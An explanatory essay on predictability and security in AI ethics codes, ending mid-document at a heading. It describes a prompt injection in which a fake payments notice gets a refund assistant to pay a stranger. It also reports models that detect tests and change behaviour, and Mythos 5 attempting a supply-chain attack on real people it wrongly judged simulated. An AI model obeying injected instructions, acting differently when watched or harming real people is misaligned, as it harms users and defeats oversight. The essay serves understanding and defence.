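# Predictable Outputs and Protection from Third-Party Compromise: The Safety and Security Principle for AI

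## What the safety and security principle says

Governments, companies and campaign groups have published dozens of codes of ethics for artificial intelligence, and most contain some version of a safety and security principle, under which an AI system should do what its makers and users intend and outsiders should not be able to subvert it. An airline's customer-service assistant can illustrate both parts. It reads passengers' messages, looks up their bookings and issues refunds where the fare rules allow, and no employee checks each payment.

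Suppose the airline cancels a flight. On Monday a passenger asks for a refund, and the assistant pays it. On Tuesday the passenger's companion, who had the same kind of ticket for the same flight, sends an identical message, and the assistant refuses, even though nobody has tampered with anything. At least one of the two passengers got the wrong answer, and neither they nor the airline could have predicted which one.

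On Wednesday, someone who has never booked a flight sends the assistant a message. It includes a fake notice from the airline's payments department, which orders the assistant to send another passenger's refund to a card number given in the message. The assistant sends the money. In this case, the sender caused the wrong result on purpose and will presumably try again.

### How the assistant works

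Such an assistant is built around a language model, which is a very large mathematical function. Given some text, the model returns a probability for every token (a short word or part of a longer one) that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers, many billions of them in a large model. Developers set the weights through training. A program feeds the model text, compares its prediction for each next token with the actual token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct prediction more likely. Further training then favours answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check.

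Inference is running the finished model to produce an output, and the prompt is the text the model works from. The airline's prompt would contain its standing instructions and the fare rules, then the passenger's message, then whatever the booking database returned. The model produces one token, software adds it to the end of the text, and the model runs again on the longer text until the reply is complete. The weights ordinarily stay the same throughout, so an airline that wants different behaviour will usually change the prompt. The model receives the whole prompt, including the airline's instructions and the passenger's words, as one sequence of tokens, and Wednesday's message exploited this.

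A model by itself only produces text. It becomes part of an agent when a surrounding program treats some of that text as commands. For example, a model might write a request to refund a certain sum on an airline booking. The program recognises the request and passes it to the payment system, so a bad request can cost the airline money. The program then adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues.

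The Monday and Tuesday example is invented, but agents do fail in this way. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on a simulated customer-service desk, where the agent talks with a user, consults a database, and changes bookings or issues refunds. They used 26 of the original test's 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found mistakes in the other 24, and ran each task five times. They also turned off random token selection in models that allowed it. Even so, agents that could complete a task often failed it on another attempt. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and overall reliability on the customer-service tasks improved only moderately over that period.

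The consistency score measures agreement among runs, so an agent that fails a task five times out of five gets a perfect score. An assistant that wrongly refused to pay both passengers would score higher than one that paid the first and refused the second. That predictability would help the airline plan somewhat, but it would not help the passengers.

Rabanser and colleagues also had a language model check the transcripts for breaches of the desk's rules, such as changing a booking without authority or skipping the identity check. The most common breach across all the models was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models broke the rules much less often, and serious breaches were rare. The researchers concede that a language model is a fallible judge, so the exact rates deserve some caution. How much these failures matter depends on whether a person reviews the agent's work before money changes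 hands. An agent that gets nine tasks in ten right and fails unpredictably on the tenth may be useful to a clerk who reviews its work, but it may be unacceptable where its output is the final action, as it is for the refund assistant.

### Where the principle comes from

The best-known account of the principle is *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a survey by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. They read 36 codes and strategies from governments, companies, advocacy groups and international bodies, and sorted the ideas they found into eight themes. One theme was safety and security, which appeared in 81% of the documents.

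The theme has four parts. Of the 36 documents, 67% mentioned security and 61% mentioned safety. Only four (11%) mentioned predictability, and three (8%) mentioned security by design, which means building protection in from the start instead of adding it afterwards. These counts don't measure how seriously anyone takes an idea. Still, most of the drafters asked for safety or security without naming predictability, even though predictable behaviour may be a defence against attackers.

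Fjeld and colleagues use "safety" to mean a system's proper internal functioning and the avoidance of unintended harm, and "security" to mean protection against outside threats. By these definitions, the mismatch between Monday and Tuesday is a small failure of safety, and Wednesday's payment is a failure of security. They noticed that the codes often combine the two, most plainly in the word "reliability", which means that a system performs as intended and also withstands compromise by unauthorised third parties (roughly, anyone other than its developer, operator and authorised users).

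"Reliable" has a narrower meaning in the airline experiments, where Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability under natural variation and incidental faults and deliberately excluded attacks. An airline could therefore buy an assistant with excellent scores on their measures and have no evidence of how it would handle Wednesday's message. Anyone who uses such a score to check whether an assistant is "reliable" as a code of ethics requires will lack the same evidence.

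### Accident and attack

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, make the distinction slightly differently. They define safety as being about unintended harm and security as being about resistance to deliberate attack, and illustrate the difference with an example from communications engineering. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line that may garble it, so she attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message by a publicly known recipe. Bob recomputes the number from the message he received, and if the two numbers differ, he knows that something went wrong on the way. This works well against noise but not against Eve, who intercepts the message, changes it and sends it on with a new checksum. To stop Eve, Alice needs a code computed with a secret key that Bob shares and Eve does not have.

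With the refund assistant, the airline might similarly run every claim through the model five times and take the majority answer, which would probably remove some of the difference between Monday and Tuesday. But if the wording of Wednesday's message works on the model at all, it may work in all five runs, and the vote will then be unanimous for the stranger. Unlike random noise, the person who wrote the message can study the defence and keep rewriting the message until the vote favours the stranger.

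Lin and colleagues describe a security problem by its asset, its adversary and its vulnerability. In Wednesday's case, the asset is the airline's money and control over who receives it, the adversary is the writer of the message, and the vulnerability is that the assistant follows instructions in text from unauthorized sources. Tuesday's case also involves an asset and a flaw, but it has no adversary.

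Sorting by intent usually gives the same answer as sorting by whether the source is inside or outside the company. One exception is an employee who quietly rewrites the assistant's instructions to pay a friend. He is an insider but means harm, and Lin and colleagues count malicious insiders among the adversaries. Another is a passenger who confuses the assistant by pasting in a garbled itinerary, since he is an outsider who means no harm. Intent seems the better guide for choosing a defence, because the airline has to know whether the other side will adapt.

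General usage is looser than either scheme. As Lin and colleagues point out, the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use of AI as a safety issue, while other writers keep the terms apart. The problems also overlap. An attacker who takes over a self-driving car has breached its security, and the crash that follows is a safety failure. Safety problems can in turn weaken security. A design flaw that makes a system too trusting makes it easier to manipulate, and an adversary can exploit a predictable bias in a system's outputs, so predictability won't necessarily keep attackers out.

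### What the codes claim for predictability

Fjeld and colleagues took their definition of predictability from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by a High-Level Expert Group. In a passage on testing, the group asked that "the outcome of the planning process" be "consistent with the input". The guidelines also contain a broader requirement of technical robustness and safety, under which systems should be resilient and secure, have a fallback plan, and be "accurate, reliable and reproducible". This requirement, too, covers both resistance to attack and consistency of output.

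"Consistent with the input" could mean that the same input should always lead to the same outcome, in which case the assistant broke the rule on Tuesday. It could also mean that the outcome should follow sensibly from the input. Wednesday's payment is a problem for both readings because it could satisfy either one. The assistant received a message requesting that money be sent to a stranger, sent it, and might do the same every time it received that message. The quoted phrase does not specify whose input should carry weight, which the rule would need to do for the payment to count as a violation.

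The best-known source for the idea that predictability helps against manipulation is the German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018). Fjeld and colleagues cited it to support their observation that the codes generally treat predictability as a means of ensuring that outsiders have not compromised a system. In the strategy, the government undertakes to assess how AI systems can become "transparent, predictable and verifiable", so as to "effectively prevent" distortion, discrimination, manipulation and other improper use. It offers no evidence that predictable systems are harder to manipulate. Even if systems with all three properties were manipulated less often, the reason might be entirely that inspectors could verify what they were doing.

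The pages around the promise deal with automated decisions about people: a person's right to have a human review such a decision, access to the criteria behind it, and auditing bodies that could look for discrimination. In this context, "manipulation" may well mean abuse by whoever runs the system, at least as much as interference by an outsider. The German Federal Government addressed security in the ordinary sense through other measures. It set a goal of strong IT security to protect AI from manipulation and misuse, and it wanted hardware and software producers to commit to security by design.

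Summaries of the principle tend to omit these qualifications. In an undated glossary entry that it labels as initial research, the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab describes predictability as a safeguard against manipulation that works by keeping outputs consistent and "free from external compromise", and cites the German strategy as an example. The German government had promised only to assess this property, but the entry treats it as one that predictable systems already have.

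The codes therefore contain two claims that need separate treatment. The first is that people should be able to foresee what an AI system will do. This is a demand, so we should ask what exactly it requires, how far current systems fall short, and what it would take to meet it. The passengers on Monday and Tuesday have an obvious interest in the answers, even if no one ever attacks the airline.

The other claim is that predictable outputs protect a system from compromise or reveal whether it has happened. This claim is factual and may be false. It also treats prevention and detection as the same thing. A bank that knows a customer's spending habits may notice when a thief uses the card, but this knowledge does not make the card harder to steal, and it helps little if the thief buys what the customer usually buys. Likewise, if the assistant's payments normally follow a steady pattern, the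 airline has some chance of spotting Wednesday's refund afterwards, provided that the person who wrote the message asked for something unusual.

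## What makes an AI system predictable

How predictable an AI system is depends on who is predicting it, what information and resources they have, and what they are trying to predict. A refund assistant may be fairly predictable to the engineer who wrote its instructions and can search its past decisions, but quite unpredictable to a passenger who sees only a chat window. Even the engineer might be sure that the assistant will answer politely and in the passenger's language, yet have no idea whether it will approve the refund. A code of ethics that requires only that systems be predictable leaves open who should be able to predict them, with what information and resources, and which aspects of their behavior should be predictable.

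### Outputs and their validity

A predictor may try to foresee the output itself, such as the wording of a reply or the sum the assistant pays, or the output's validity, meaning whether it meets some stated measure, such as being correct or harmless. An output can be completely predictable even when its validity is not. Suppose the airline replaced its assistant with a program that approves every refund. Anyone could foresee the output, but to foresee which approvals would be mistakes, they would have to apply the fare rules to each booking, which is the job the program was supposed to do.

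*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, makes the same point about a classifier that gives every item the same label. The researchers want predictability research to focus on validity, partly because people often use AI to get outputs they could not have produced themselves. A company that asks a language model for a marketing speech hopes to be surprised by the result, but would still like to know beforehand that the speech will follow the outline, offend nobody and help sell the product.

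### Measuring unpredictability

To say how predictable a system is, we need a way to grade forecasts. A common one is the Brier score. Before each case, the forecaster states a probability that the output will be valid. Afterwards, a valid output counts as 1 and an invalid one as 0, and the score is the square of the difference between forecast and result, averaged over all the cases:

Brier score = average of (forecast − result)²

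If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the assistant will handle a claim correctly, the score for that claim is 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines a system's unpredictability, Q, as the lowest average loss that any predictor within a stated budget can reach. For a system with no memory of earlier cases, the definition comes to this:

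Q = min E[ S( p̂(i, s, u), v ) ], taking the minimum over all predictors p̂ in the family F

Here i is the case (such as one refund claim), s is the system, u is the user and v is whether the result is valid. The predictor p̂ uses i, s and u to estimate the probability that the result will be valid. S is a loss, such as the Brier score, and E averages it over cases, weighted by how often each occurs. The family F contains only predictors that stay within the budget, which may limit data, computing power, memory or time. A fuller version of the formula covers systems and users that change over time, and forecasts about the distant future.

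Nobody can try every predictor in a large family, so researchers report the best one they found. The measured value of Q is therefore an upper limit, and someone may later find a pattern that lowers it.

The paper illustrates the definition with six imaginary self-driving systems. Each has an average validity of 62.5%, so a buyer who looked only at averages could not choose between them. The first struggles with winding roads and the second with fog, and a simple formula with one input can forecast where each will fail. The third and fourth respond to a combination of bends and fog, so a predictor needs to use both features to do well on them. The last two have such irregular patterns of failure, if any, that simple formulas help little. If each journey simply succeeded or failed, a forecaster who knew only the average would say 62.5% every time and get a Brier score of about 0.23, hardly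 better than always saying 50%.

Some unpredictability remains however large the predictor's budget. If a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, a forecaster who knows everything about it can do no better than say 70% before each toss. The expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, where lower is better. Always saying 100% would have an expected score of 0.30. A refund assistant whose model selects tokens at random is partly unpredictable in the same way. A poor score may therefore come from chance in the system or from a predictor that has missed something, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

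### The validity envelope

A low Q is not enough to recommend a system. An assistant that gets every claim wrong has a Q of zero, the same as one that gets every claim right, because a predictor that gives it a 0% chance of being right each time is never mistaken. The airline needs a set of cases in which it can foresee good results.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls this set the validity envelope. More exactly, it is the largest part of the mix of cases in which expected validity is at least ω and the loss in predicting validity is at most σ. The airline might require 99% correct decisions and a Brier score of no more than 0.01. Single-ticket claims on flights that the airline itself cancelled might meet both conditions, while claims on trips shared with a partner airline might not. The assistant could then settle the first kind and pass the second to staff. The envelope is empty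 for the assistant that is always wrong, but an operator can make good use of a system that fails badly on some cases if the operator can tell which cases those are.

A boundary set by a cautious predictor also excludes cases that the system would have handled well. The paper describes an early example from 2022, in which researchers used four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 to reformat messy data. They built a small predictor and rejected every item with less than a 1% predicted chance of success. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. A stricter threshold would have removed more of both.

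*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this trade-off that scores a language model paired with a predictor. The predictor estimates the model's chance of success on each question without seeing its answer, and rejects those where the estimate falls below a threshold. The threshold is just high enough to keep the error rate on the remaining questions under a chosen limit, such as 5% or 20%, and the pair's score is the share of questions that remain.

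They give an invented example in which one system answers 66% of questions correctly and its predictor has a Brier score of 0.132. Another system answers 50% correctly, but its predictor has a better score, 0.029. The less accurate system is preferable in this example because its predictor is much better at identifying which answers are correct. The airline might reasonably make the same choice if it had enough staff to handle the other half of the claims. If it had nobody to handle them, the more accurate assistant could well be the better choice.

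### Determinism and explanation

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. In principle, a predictor with unlimited resources could therefore foresee every result, provided the judgement of what counts as valid doesn't vary either. Finding that predictor may be hopeless in practice. A deterministic assistant might pay when one passenger writes "my flight was cancelled" and refuse when another writes "they cancelled my flight". Passengers would have no way to anticipate this behaviour, even though it is perfectly repeatable. An engineer could first run each message through a copy of the assistant to see what it would do, but would still have to work out whether the output was right.

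A system can also be random yet predictable for many purposes. If an assistant mishandled a random 1% of claims, a forecaster who gave every claim a 99% chance of being handled correctly would have a Brier score of about 0.01. The airline could set aside money for the errors, though that might be less reassuring to the passengers affected.

Explaining a system's behaviour is also different from predicting it, because an explanation usually comes afterwards. When a delivery robot fails to bring a parcel, an engineer may be able to find out why, but the customer would have preferred a warning before the robot set off. Explanations can still help with prediction. Someone who learns that fog blinds a car's cameras can avoid using the car in fog. But a language model can produce a plausible, human-sounding explanation of an answer without giving the real cause. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a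 2025 study by Steyvers and others in which explanations written by language models did not enable people to judge reliably whether a statement was correct.

### Systems smarter than their predictors

All this assumes that someone can predict the system at all. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argued that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a smarter-than-human system will do, even if they know its ultimate goals. He supposes, for contradiction, that a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. That person could then make the same decisions by working out what the system would do and doing it, and so would be as smart as the system. This contradicts the definition, so the supposition must be false.

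The last inference seems too quick. Someone who ran a copy of the program, or worked through its steps by hand, could match its decisions without understanding them. Yampolskiy might answer that the program would then be doing the predicting, which is a reasonable reply if the predictor is a person with no tools. But the proof then depends on how much computation the predictor can use, which it doesn't specify.

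AI systems can also be hard to predict for reasons other than their intelligence. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever produce a particular output. He also says that a system less capable than a person may be hard to predict if it searches for solutions where people don't look.

Yampolskiy does not deny that statistical forecasts can beat guesswork, and some of his examples involve systems that are partly predictable. The developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and of AlphaZero, a later program that mastered Go and chess, could foresee that their programs would play to win, but not which move they would choose on a given turn. Yampolskiy quotes contributors to Arbital, an online reference work, who call this state "Vingean uncertainty" after the novelist Vernor Vinge. They argue that as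 a program gets smarter, we become less confident of its exact actions and more confident of the final outcome. In a related reply to Vinge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if we knew the values of a future superintelligence, we could predict a good deal about the world it would create.

So a person may be unable to foresee a system's actions and still foresee their validity. How far this helps depends on how validity is measured. In chess, only the result counts, and the program is built to achieve it. Suppose, however, that the airline rewarded its refund assistant for closing complaints quickly. A very capable assistant would predictably succeed, perhaps by paying everyone, or perhaps by convincing passengers that they had no rights. Yampolskiy emphasizes that many routes lead to any given goal, that most of them are undesirable, and that in real tasks people may not know the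 goal precisely.

The measure of validity must therefore count any harm the system does while pursuing its goal. Confidence in a system's competence does little to help predict such harm, because competence makes success likely only at what the system is aiming for. Predicting anything else requires evidence of how the system behaves.

Some safety measures work without anyone foreseeing every action an AI system will take. If an airline's payment system rejects any refund larger than the ticket price, the airline can limit its loss on each ticket without knowing what its AI assistant will try, provided the assistant can't bypass the check. Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make perfectly safe AI impossible, which would follow if safety always required foreseeing every action.

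### How well outside predictors do

People without special tools have been poor at predicting when a language model will succeed. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2024 test by Carlini in which people did only slightly better at this than random guessing for GPT-4. A model can also estimate its own chance of success, or an outside predictor, often called an assessor, can learn to estimate it from records of the model's past successes and failures.

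The most thorough recent attempt is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues presented in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (*Nature*, 2026). They wrote 18 rubrics, each of which rates a question from 0 to 5 or above on one kind of demand. Some demands are abilities, such as logical reasoning, some are areas of knowledge, and two are other things that make a question hard, such as its length. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Five people also rated a sample, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with their consensus.

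The researchers then tested 15 language models on the questions and worked out each model's ability on each scale, which is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. One mid-sized model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rates only 2 and 1 on those scales, and the model answered 90.5% of them correctly. On a set of olympiad problems rated around 4 and 5, it got 13.3%. Both sets are meant to test mathematical reasoning, so a buyer who saw only one score would have badly misjudged the other.

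To predict whether the model would answer a particular question correctly, the researchers trained an assessor on the 18 ratings plus a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They graded the assessor by AUROC, which is the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a random question the model got right than to a random question the model got wrong. A perfect assessor scores 1, and one that uses only the model's average accuracy scores 0.5, because it gives every question the same probability.

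The assessor's average AUROC, weighted towards the more accurate models, was 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on new tasks, and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. Its predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks. An airline could use such forecasts to estimate how many claims its assistant would get wrong next month. They are less useful for deciding which claims to hold back, because at an AUROC of 0.75, if one claim is handled correctly and another incorrectly, the assessor ranks the two the wrong way round about a quarter of the time. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account for general readers, reports "~88% accuracy" on new tasks, but in the *Nature* paper 0.88 is the AUROC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which is not the percentage of forecasts that were correct.

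In a preprint of the same work, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) reported how much AUROC fell on new benchmarks for each model. The drop was generally larger for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer (0.05 to 0.11), than for the others (0.01 to 0.06). The researchers attributed the decline to gaps in the range of questions and a shortage of questions hard enough for strong models to fail often, which the assessor needs to learn from. That explanation is plausible, and better data may fix the problem. But the strongest model they tested was OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and its successors will find even fewer of those questions hard.

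ADeLe's questions also call for answers, whereas the refund assistant takes actions. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tried to forecast the success of agents on single programming tasks. They borrowed a method that examiners use for school tests, in which the chance of success depends on the gap between the candidate's ability and the question's difficulty. They split the agent's ability into a part for the language model and a part for the surrounding program, or scaffold:

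chance of success = σ(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance of success is 50%, and if ability is one unit higher, it is about 73%. The researchers estimated the difficulty of new tasks from features such as the problem description, the relevant code, the automatic tests and an expert's solution. Their forecasts clearly beat simple averages on all four benchmarks. The method can also cover a new pairing of a model and a scaffold, as long as its data include each of them in other pairings.

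A benchmark designer already has the expert's solution and can save the cost of running every agent, but an airline that already had the correct decision wouldn't need the assistant. In addition, when agents had attempted a task several times, Ge and colleagues' main analysis kept only the majority result. A forecast of that result would not have explained why only one of Monday's and Tuesday's passengers got a refund.

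### When a test looks like a test

Assessors base their forecasts on tests, so the forecasts are reliable only to the extent that the tests resemble real use. Passengers may send kinds of claims that the testers never thought of. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which has become a problem with the most capable models.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before their release, published its latest findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was tested and, in 96% of the episodes in one test, considered whether it was being evaluated. That figure comes from a single test, and a model can consider whether it is being evaluated without believing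 that it is or acting on the possibility. A model might even raise the question just as often in real use, in which case the suspicion alone would not make it behave differently in tests.

Anthropic's own audits provide more direct evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critical post on the forum LessWrong, examined these audits in November 2026. Anthropic's investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge model then scored each transcript. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. For three earlier models, the figures were between 32% and 36%.

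As cheema notes, Anthropic said little or nothing about which way those choices went or how much they changed, so nobody can correct a forecast for them. If a model takes extra care when it suspects a test, its results will look too good. Experts disagree about how much this happens. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the institute explained newer models' better test behavior than Mythos 5's differently, one citing improved training and the other awareness of being evaluated.

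A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity evaluations, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) against real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so its answers were a poor guide to its actions. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour to a lesser degree. The researchers advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning describes the whole situation as a simulation.

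cheema uses the term "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes that it is being evaluated. The airline could get a rough idea of its assistant's invariance by having staff check a sample of live refund decisions, then putting the same claims through its usual test set-up and comparing the error rates. If the assistant made noticeably more mistakes with live passengers, the airline would have to redraw the validity envelope from the live results.

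## Why the same input can give different outputs

The refund assistant can give different answers to the same claim, so even a test that matched real use perfectly would leave some doubt about how it will behave. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the software around a language model usually selects tokens at random. Much of the rest comes from rounding differences that depend on how many other customers are using the server at the time.

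### Random selection and temperature

The model gives every possible next token a score, and software converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the scores affect the probabilities. The software then draws a token using these probabilities. Suppose the assistant has written "Your refund is". At a temperature of 1, the next token has a 60% chance of being "approved" and a 40% chance of being "refused". At a temperature of 0.5 the split becomes 69% to 31%, and at 2 it becomes 55% to 45%. At a temperature of zero, the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score, so the passenger should get "approved" every time.

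Randomness makes a model's writing more varied and creative, as Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-42*, and Rabanser and colleagues add that an agent may need a temperature above zero to reach its best accuracy. Variety has no obvious value in a refund decision, so the airline would probably set the temperature to zero if it could, but the reasoning models that Rabanser and colleagues tested don't let customers change it.

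A formula produces these seemingly random draws from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed always produces the same draws. An operator who fixed the seed could therefore repeat a reply exactly if the model's scores were the same both times. A temperature of zero relies on the same condition, which ordinary servers don't meet.

### Rounding and server load

Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps only a limited number of significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, illustrates this with a format that keeps three digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but the format can only store 1250. Because each addition may lose digits in this way, the order of the additions affects the total:

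(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change 10²⁰ when added to it. In the second, the two huge numbers cancel before 0.1 is added. The company also took eight numbers whose true total is zero and added them in 10,000 random orders, which gave 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and graphics chips (GPUs) split the work among many small processors. Thinking Machines Lab found that varying output is mostly not caused by these processors finishing in an unpredictable order, which had been a common explanation. When its researchers repeated a large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, they got exactly the same result every time. Kernels, the programs that carry out such operations on the chip, normally add in a fixed order when a model generates text, but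 that order depends on the amount of work.

The amount of work varies because a server processes many customers' requests together in a batch. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect with a request that needs the sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the request is alone, the chip splits the sum between two processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If three other requests arrive at the same time, there is enough work to give each processor whole requests, and the chip computes ((a + b) + c) + d. The results may differ in their last digits. The presence of other customers' requests can therefore change the answer, although nothing those customers wrote leaks into it. No customer can see or control how busy the server is.

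These differences usually have no visible effect, because one token scores well above the others. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the model then continues from different text. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time and again on a busy server. The two versions of a reply often matched for hundreds of tokens, but most hardly matched after the first difference.

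Thinking Machines Lab gave one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. The most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so outputs can differ without either being wrong. When the company switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

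Rounding can also change what an agent does. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the shape of the batch altered the command a model wrote in two of 188 test queries, or about 1%. A different command isn't always wrong, but an airline that pays thousands of refunds would notice a few extra errors. On one type of GPU, a standard attention program (attention is the step in which a model relates tokens to one another) gave varying results even for a request processed alone. In one case a token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5, which was enough for another token to outscore it. The variation stopped when the researchers turned that program off.

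### The price of determinism

A kernel that must always add in the same order can't always use the fastest method. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies in its normal mode, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after one improvement, which is still about 62% slower than normal. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that within weeks the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running models on servers, had cut the average slowdown to about 34%. They also let users set a seed for each request, which makes replies repeatable at temperatures above zero. Even so, they recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results. vLLM, a rival program, has a similar mode that disables some optimisations, according to its documentation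 page *Batch Invariance*.

SGLang's deterministic mode slows every request in the batch, including those from customers who don't need repeatable answers. Gond and colleagues measured a server that was generating 931 tokens a second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch slowed to about 415 tokens a second. Their system, LLM-42, lets the server generate tokens at full speed and then checks only the requests that need deterministic answers. The check recomputes a few dozen tokens at a time, always in a group of the same size, so the order of addition never changes. The server keeps the tokens that match, discards everything after the first mismatch, and resumes from there. In the same test, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens a second. The airline could use it to make refund decisions repeatable without checking small talk.

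Another approach is to keep the ordinary kernels but always give them a batch of the same shape. Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, reads each prompt separately and then fills any empty places in the batch, which had up to 256 places in their tests, with dummy entries. It handled between 15% and 324% more work than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. But the dummy entries waste computation when the server is quiet. With one real request and more than 64 places, CoRun was slower than vLLM's mode. It therefore suits large overnight test runs better than a chat service with few customers.

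BlockLock, Qi and colleagues' system, fixes the shape of the work for one protected request while other requests still share the batch. Replies to the same request matched in about 53% of comparisons under ordinary batching and in all of them under BlockLock. The version for vLLM took 5.4% to 6.9% longer on average than vLLM's normal mode. A version for PyTorch, a general machine-learning library, took less than 1% longer than ordinary batching, but 43.5% longer for one group of code-editing requests. BlockLock also requires the operator to set the batch size in advance.

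The Chinese company DeepSeek rewrote its kernels to be both batch-invariant and fast. One attention kernel handles a full load, while a second spreads the last few requests over more processors, still adding numbers in the same order as the first. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the remaining overhead in generating text as negligible but gives no timings. If the claim is right, much of the early slowdown came from unfinished engineering, and determinism itself may slow generation very little. Other companies would still have to do similar work for their own models and chips.

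These teams measured different things on different machines, so their figures can't be ranked reliably. There is also some doubt about how well the deterministic modes work. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines deterministic inference as giving scores identical to the last bit for the same prompt and random state on a fixed set-up, however the server batches requests, splits long prompts or reuses stored work. The team tested two configurations each of vLLM's and SGLang's deterministic modes. Three of the four configurations passed all 784 comparisons with a small model from Meta, but all four failed some comparisons in every category with a small model from Google.

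A mismatch in the last bit rarely changes a word, and Qin and colleagues accept that these modes may be adequate for their intended uses. For users who need a stronger guarantee, they built Vosti, an inference program with a computer-checked proof of determinism. The proof depends on stated assumptions, including that the compiler and chip behave as expected. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant configurations, but more slowly than either program's normal mode.

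### Success on repeated attempts

The airline doesn't need every reply to match word for word. It needs the assistant to handle a claim correctly each time, and a high average can hide how rarely that happens. If an agent has a 90% chance of completing a task and each attempt is independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, or 43%.

To have a 90% chance of eight successes, it would need to succeed about 98.7% of the time on each attempt.

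This calculation assumes that every task is equally risky. Suppose instead that there are ten equally common kinds of claim, and the assistant always handles nine of them correctly and always gets the tenth wrong. Its average is still 90%, but 90% of claims would succeed in all eight attempts. If repeated attempts at each task are independent, 43% is the lowest possible share for an assistant that averages 90%.

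Rabanser and colleagues' measure of outcome consistency separates these two assistants:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, a task with p = 0.9 scores 0.64, and a task with p = 0.5 scores 0. The chance that two attempts at the same task have the same result is (1 + score) / 2. At p = 0.9, two passengers with the same claim would get equally good decisions 82% of the time, and at p = 0.5 only half the time. With five attempts per task, chance raises the measured score somewhat, so an agent with p = 0.5 would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

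### The Princeton experiments

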